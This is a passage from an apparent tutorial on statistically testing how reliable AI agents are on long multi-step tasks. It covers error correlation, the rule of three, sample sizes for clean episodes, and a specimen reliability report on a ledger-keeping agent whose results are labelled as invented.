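| Task length | Prediction | Models below it | Models above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | p² | 6 | 4 |
| Long | p⁴ | 2 | 8 |

The multipliers are also rough. Medium tasks (5 to 30 minutes of human time) are probably more than twice as long as short ones (up to 5 minutes). Larger multipliers would lower the predictions, so more models would exceed them.

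As with the earlier mixtures of easy and hard ledgers, differences between tasks push results above the prediction, so the six results below it at medium length are more notable than they look.

Even so, they don't show that risk rises during a run, because the longer tasks may just be harder. One short software task is to fix an off-by-one error, while a long one is to add login protection to a web application. Testing whether risk rises during a run would require steps of the same kind at every length, which a ledger provides.

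Khanal and colleagues' explanation, that errors tend to occur together, would have the opposite effect. If two steps each succeed 90% of the time, both succeed 81% of the time when their errors are independent and 90% of the time when their errors always coincide. An agent that stays confused after its first error makes more errors in total, but it doesn't have fewer error-free runs.

The paper's advice to split long tasks into short ones also depends on someone being able to check each part and redo any that fail. DeepSeek V3 completed 92.9% of short tasks, so without those retries it would complete four in a row only 74% of the time, less than the 79.8% it achieved on the longest tasks.

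### How many clean episodes are enough

Suppose the club wants 95% confidence that at least 90% of its 1,000-record ledgers will be clean. If the true share were only 90%, the chance of n clean ledgers in a row would be 0.9^n. This first drops below 5% at n = 29, where it is 4.7%, so the club needs 29 full episodes without a violation.

The rule of three, used earlier for benchmark scores, follows from the same reasoning. After n clean episodes, the highest plausible failure rate x at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − x)^n = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, x is about 3/n. For 29 episodes, the rule gives 10.3%, and the exact figure is 9.8%. The rule is useful here because, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, the ordinary standard error is zero after a perfect record, which doesn't mean that the agent can't fail.

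| Share of clean episodes to show | Episodes needed with no violation | With one failed episode | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The operator has to choose a row and column before starting, because an operator who restarts the count after each violation will eventually get 29 clean episodes in a row from almost any agent. An agent also needs to be well above the target to have a good chance of passing. If 95% of its ledgers are clean, it has only a 23% chance of getting through 29 without a violation. If 99% are clean, the chance is 75%.

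Running the same 29,000 steps as 2,900 ledgers of ten records, all in parallel, would be cheaper and faster. If all of them were clean, the club could conclude that at most about 0.1% of ledgers go wrong in the first ten records. With a constant hazard, this would imply that at least 90% of 1,000-record ledgers are clean, the same result as from the long runs. But the short runs provide no evidence that the hazard is constant and none about step 500, and Agent C would pass all 2,900 of them.

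The 29 episodes should also use 29 different ledgers, since repeated runs of one ledger tend to fail together. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and estimated the standard error of the average success rate at 7.3 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points when the 400 runs were treated as independent. But pass^8 needs at least eight runs of every ledger, which would raise the total from 29 episodes to 232.

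### A specimen report

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes the many studies that report only single-attempt success, often from one run, and rarely state the number of runs. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) ask that a reliability claim come with a definition of failure, the conditions under which the claim holds, and evidence from the exact configuration in use. Changing the model, prompt or tools can invalidate that evidence.

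A report should also state what ended each episode. In a trial by Khanal and colleagues, three free models reached their daily quotas after the short tasks but before the long ones, which inflated their apparent success by up to 15%.

Here is how a report on the ledger agent might look, with invented results:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim to test | At least 90% of 1,000-record ledgers are clean, at 95% confidence |
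| Protocol | Ledger protocol 1.3: one JSON record per transaction, with number, amount and balance, and no other text |
| Checker | Version 2.1: strict parser, then schema, then values recomputed from the opening balance. It accepted a million correct records and rejected all 40 planted errors |
| Model and settings | Model X, snapshot of November 1, 2026; prompt 7; reasoning on; constrained decoding off; full history in context |
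| Episodes | 80 different ledgers, one run each; transactions arrive one at a time; amounts up to four digits |
| Step limit | 1,000 |
| How episodes ended | 75 at the step limit, 3 at a violation, 2 in server outages (after steps 350 and 700) |
| Censoring | Outages and the step limit; stopping early counts as a violation, but no agent did so |
| Causes of violation | Wrong balance at steps 212 and 640; a remark after the record at step 871 |
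| Repair policy | None in this run. In a second run with two retries per record, the checker rejected five first attempts, the first retry fixed each one, and all 80 ledgers ended without a faulty record |
| Repeat the test if | The model, prompt, protocol, checker or typical ledger changes |

| Step | Episodes at risk | Survival | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 79 | 98.8% | 91.5% to 99.8% |
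| 500 | 78 | 98.8% | 91.5% to 99.8% |
| 750 | 76 | 97.5% | 90.3% to 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 75 | 96.2% | 88.7% to 98.8% |

The claim passes narrowly. It concerns only the lower limit, so the whole 5% risk of error can go on that side. This raises the limit from the 88.7% in the table to 90.5%. The data can't establish a 99% horizon, because a single violation in 80 ledgers takes the curve below 99%. By the rule of three, the true rate of ledgers with a faulty record could be as high as about 4% for the system with retries, even though the second run had none.
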